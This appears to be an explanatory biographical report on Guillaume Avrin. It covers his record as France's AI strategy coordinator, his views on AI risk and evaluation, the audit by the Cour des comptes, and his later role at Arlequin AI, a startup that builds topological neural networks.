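Avrin was suspicious of the debate about existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He told the councillors that the people promoting this idea in the English-speaking world wanted to block open-source models and keep the profits for themselves. He thought that Europe had accepted it remarkably fast, and that people who pushed for very strict rules in the AI Act were using American arguments while believing they were resisting American influence.

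This is the weakest part of what he said at the hearing. Some companies do have a commercial interest in restricting open models, but their warnings could still be true. He offered no evidence about the size of the risk.

He took other dangers more seriously. He said disinformation was "already happening" everywhere, while help with building chemical weapons was perhaps not the most immediate risk. He wanted tools to help people recognise AI-generated content, reliable watermarks (hidden signals that mark it as artificial) and better tests of the most advanced models. He announced plans for a centre of expertise to run such tests.

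His years at LNE shaped his view of the British government, which had hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023. He accused it of acting as if it had invented AI evaluation, when the EU and its members had already put nearly €300 million into testing facilities. He ranked France, and probably LNE, second in the world for AI evaluation. But he saw value in Britain's method, in which testers spend days trying to make a model do something dangerous, such as write a computer virus. The word for this method in the transcript is "rectiligne" (straight), almost certainly a mishearing of "red teaming".

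He also described plans for an "Olympics of AI", in which the best teams in the world would compete in evaluation campaigns over several years. France would choose the measurements, so that foreign companies could not impose theirs. The plan resembled the robot competitions he had run at LNE. The Cour des comptes lists no such competition among the schemes in phase two.

He said that Europe already assesses medical AI as if no doctor were checking its answers, even when the manufacturer intends a doctor to check them. He found this reassuring because he expected people to question AI less as it improves.

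### Rankings, steering and the Villani report

Avrin's best-known result is France's rise from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index, an international ranking. He placed the rise between 2023 and 2024, while the Cour des comptes placed it between September 2024 and September 2025. Avrin is almost certainly right, because ActuIA published his article on 3 May 2025, before a September 2025 ranking could have existed. But the earlier date weakens the case for crediting phase two, because its largest scheme, the university clusters, received its first commitments only in November 2024.

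Avrin and the court also disagreed about hardware for embedded AI. Avrin described French companies as among the best placed in Europe. The court accepted that this was true of several of them but called the sector fragile, because its companies struggled to raise money and to stand out from foreign competitors.

Avrin described the strategy's governance as streamlined, but the court found it complex. Some of the problems began before his appointment. The government had launched phase two without evaluating phase one, and companies and universities then had to wait while several layers of officials approved each large project. Avrin is more clearly responsible for how his office tracked progress. It relied mainly on consulting senior experts, arguing that indicators would quickly go out of date. Consulting experts is a reasonable way to choose priorities in a fast-moving field, but relying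 on it makes it harder to show afterwards what the spending achieved. The court asked for measurable objectives in April 2023, and they were introduced in 2024.

The court's main recommendation was a dedicated general secretariat to steer AI policy across ministries, a job that was probably always too big for a coordinator and a deputy.

About a third of the Villani report's recommendations had still largely not been carried out in 2025. The court credits phase one with research centres and computing power, and phase two with wider coverage. It found the biggest gaps in training outside specialist courses, adoption by businesses and AI in public services. No money from the strategy had gone to public services since 2023, because they fell outside France 2030's remit and were not a priority in any other budget.

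The government's account was much more favourable. In February 2025 the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle declared that the strategy had made France a champion of AI. The same month, the government announced €109 billion of private investment for the coming years, mostly in data centres and computing. After the audit came out, Antoine Valentin put a written question to the minister for AI, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, which contrasted announcements like these with the court's findings.

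## International safety work, departure and Arlequin AI, 2024 to 2026

While he was coordinator, Avrin also represented France on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of the British safety summit of November 2023. Avrin was on the panel for the interim edition of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025.

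Governments and a few international bodies, such as the EU and the UN, nominate the panel's members. The members give technical feedback, but a separate group of researchers writes the text and has the final say. According to the forewords, the contributing experts disagree on some major questions. Avrin's name in the list of contributors therefore shows that France chose him to comment, not that he agreed with any particular finding.

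The report's interim edition came out on 17 May 2024. Eleven days later, Avrin told Paris councillors that people who promoted the idea of existential risk wanted to block open-source models. The report takes the possibility of losing control of AI more seriously than that. According to its January 2025 edition, some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

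The report's discussion of testing is closer to Avrin's own work. The January 2025 edition describes current evaluations as mostly "spot checks", which can miss hazards because test conditions differ from real use. Avrin had spent years on this problem at LNE with weeding robots, but this does not show that he influenced the passage.

The next edition appeared in February 2026, by which time he had left the government.

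### INESIA

At the end of January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit, the French government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It is a way of getting existing bodies to work together and has no separate legal status. It has four members:

- LNE
- Inria
- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators

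The DGE and the SGDSN (the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security) steer INESIA. Its work covers risks to national security, technical support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models.

The institute brought together Avrin's former employer and the directorate where he then worked. It also resembles the centre of expertise for testing advanced models that he had announced to the Paris councillors eight months earlier. He probably helped prepare the institute, though this is an inference from his post and his earlier announcement.

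### Leaving the government

Avrin left the coordinator's post in June 2025. In July, ActuIA reported that he was joining Arlequin AI as Chief Go-to-Market and Public Sector Officer. "Go-to-market" covers everything involved in getting a product to customers. His duties included business development, deciding how to package what the company sells, partnerships, public affairs and relations with large public and private customers.

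He said he was continuing his commitment to AI in the public interest, but with "the speed, boldness, and agility of a deeptech startup". He also praised the company's vision of sovereign, transparent AI that serves democratic decision-makers. Such reasons are common in appointment announcements and do little to explain why he left when he did.

The ActuIA article is generous to him in places. It credits him with more than €130 million for digital commons, over twice the Cour des comptes' figure.

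As coordinator, he argued that the state should use its contracts to help French technology companies grow. Since July 2025 his new job has given him a commercial interest in that policy, which matters when weighing his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

### Who succeeded him

When Avrin's move became public, the economy ministry was still looking for a new coordinator. In a written question of 14 July 2026, the deputy Valentin stated that the post had stayed empty from July 2025 until a successor arrived in March 2026, and that nobody had steered the strategy for those eight months. He did not name the successor. He asked the government which decisions the vacancy had delayed and how it would avoid another.

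Valentin credited his dates to the audit by the Cour des comptes, but the court published that audit in November 2025, so it can't have recorded an arrival in March 2026. He may have added newer information without saying so, or confused this gap with the earlier one, before Avrin's own appointment. A long vacancy after June 2025 is plausible, but the question is poor evidence for its exact length.

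### What Arlequin AI sells

Hugo Micheron and Antoine Jardin founded Arlequin AI in 2024. Micheron is a political scientist who studies jihadism, and Jardin was a research engineer at the CNRS. FW.MEDIA's *ARLEQUIN AI lève 28 millions d’euros pour construire une alternative européenne* (2026) traces the idea for the company to Micheron's doctoral research. Between 2014 and 2019 he interviewed members of Islamic State and al-Qaeda in French prisons after their return from Syria, and spoke to their families and neighbours. He then had to work out how scattered people and places had come to form a system. The company wants to automate part of that work.

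When Avrin joined Arlequin AI, the company publicly pitched its product mainly as a way to understand online information. In July 2025, ActuIA described a platform called HuDEx (Human Data Explorer), which used large language models and social science to map trends on the web and social networks. By September 2026, the company was presenting itself as a developer of a different kind of AI, the topological neural network, and its platform also took in documents, transactions, video and operational data. This later pitch, which attracted most of the company's money, came more than a year after Avrin joined.

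Micheron explained the current product with an example from money laundering, reported in Butcher's *France’s Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture* (2026). Each payment in a scheme may look legal, but together the payments show one person sending money back to himself through a chain of proxies. SiliconANGLE's *Arlequin AI raises €28M to build novel AI models* (2026) gives a larger case, a counterterrorism investigation with billions of data points from thousands of seized devices. The company also lists fraud, cybersecurity and AI safety as possible uses.

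### How a topological network differs

The usual way to represent connected data is a graph, a set of points with links between pairs of them. A point might be a bank account, and a link might be a payment. A graph neural network gives each point a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring points. After a few rounds, each list contains information about the point's surroundings, which the network can use to predict, say, whether an account is suspicious.

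This method is known to miss some differences in how accounts are connected. Suppose six accounts have each traded with exactly two others. They could form one ring of six or two separate rings of three. If every account starts with the same numbers, a standard graph network can't tell these cases apart, because every account has two identical neighbours in both.

A topological network can also assign numbers to larger groups, such as three accounts that all trade with one another. It would find two such groups in the second case and none in the first. In practice the advantage is often smaller, because real accounts differ in their amounts, dates and owners, and an ordinary graph network can use those differences.

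Micheron's money laundering example doesn't show that the new method is needed either. A payment that returns to its sender is a loop in a graph, and existing graph software can search for loops. The loop is harder to find when the sender has split the money and hidden who owns the accounts. Topological networks might help with this, but that needs to be tested.

The founders also say that their approach can do some complex analysis with much less computing power. That is plausible compared with a large language model, but a topological network has more to compute than an ordinary graph network because it also handles groups larger than pairs. Among 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. A topological network is practical only if it ignores most of those groups, for example by keeping only the ones that occur in the data.

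Jardin told Butcher that users can trace each result back to the raw data and formally verify how the system produced it. Tracing would help an investigator check that the payments behind an accusation really happened. But it wouldn't reveal the cases the system had missed, or how many innocent people had similar patterns of payments. For that, the company would need error rates from tests on cases with known answers.

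### The €28 million round

Arlequin AI announced on 10 September 2026 that it had raised €28 million, more than six times the €4.4 million it raised in June 2025. The Swiss fund redalpine and the Polish fund OTB Ventures led the round. The other new investors included Bpifrance's Defence Innovation Fund and the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. Two earlier investors, Vsquared Ventures and 10x Founders, increased their stakes.

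This is a large sum for a two-year-old company but a small one for AI development. SiliconANGLE noted that Mistral received €3 billion in the same week, about a hundred times as much.

The company told Butcher that governments and large organisations in four European countries already used its technology. It had about 50 employees, including 35 engineers and 15 PhDs, researchers and data scientists. These categories probably overlap, since together they would account for the entire staff. The company had opened offices in London and Berlin and planned to open a research laboratory in Silicon Valley by the end of 2026.

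On 7 December 2026 the company announced a partnership with the cloud provider Scaleway to train its models on Nvidia's B300 chips, a few days after signing a research agreement with Inria. Scaleway belongs to Iliad, the telecoms group Niel founded. The partners did not disclose the price, the number of chips or the length of the deal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Arlequin AI mise sur les GPU B300 de Scaleway* (2026).

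### Questions about the company

FW.MEDIA wrote that Arlequin AI still had to show that its architecture could outperform the graph analysis platforms that governments and large companies already use. Three months later, Le Monde Informatique noted that the company had published no comparative results with the Scaleway announcement.

This is a serious gap by the standards Avrin promoted at LNE. He argued that people could trust even an opaque system after thorough enough testing under realistic conditions. An explainable system needs the same tests, because a clear explanation can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The founders are also aiming at fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Baba Aissa (2026) names security, defence and finance in *On ne confierait pas à un modèle de langage le pilotage*.

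Other doubts concern how the company has grown. In *Hugo Micheron, le djihadologue en quête d’un Palantir français*, Fayol and Gastineau (2026) argue that Micheron is using the network he built as an expert on radicalisation to develop the business, and that he risks moving too fast. In July 2026, for instance, he was part of President Macron's delegation to Syria. They also observe that finding hidden patterns in huge amounts of messy data is an old "big data" promise, though they accept that AI has brought real progress.

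They also explain why French officials might want such a product. The DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, recently stopped using the American data analysis company Palantir after years of working with it, amid concern about depending on a foreign supplier. A French product would reduce that dependence, though its results wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

These questions concern the company and its founders. Micheron and Jardin made the technical claims, and none of the coverage attributes them to Avrin.

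### His position in December 2026

ActuIA's July 2025 article is the latest dated confirmation of Avrin's post at Arlequin AI, so it is uncertain whether he still held it in December 2026. Neither Butcher's nor SiliconANGLE's report on the September 2026 funding round mentions him, but this is weak evidence that he had left, since fundraising stories usually focus on founders and investors.
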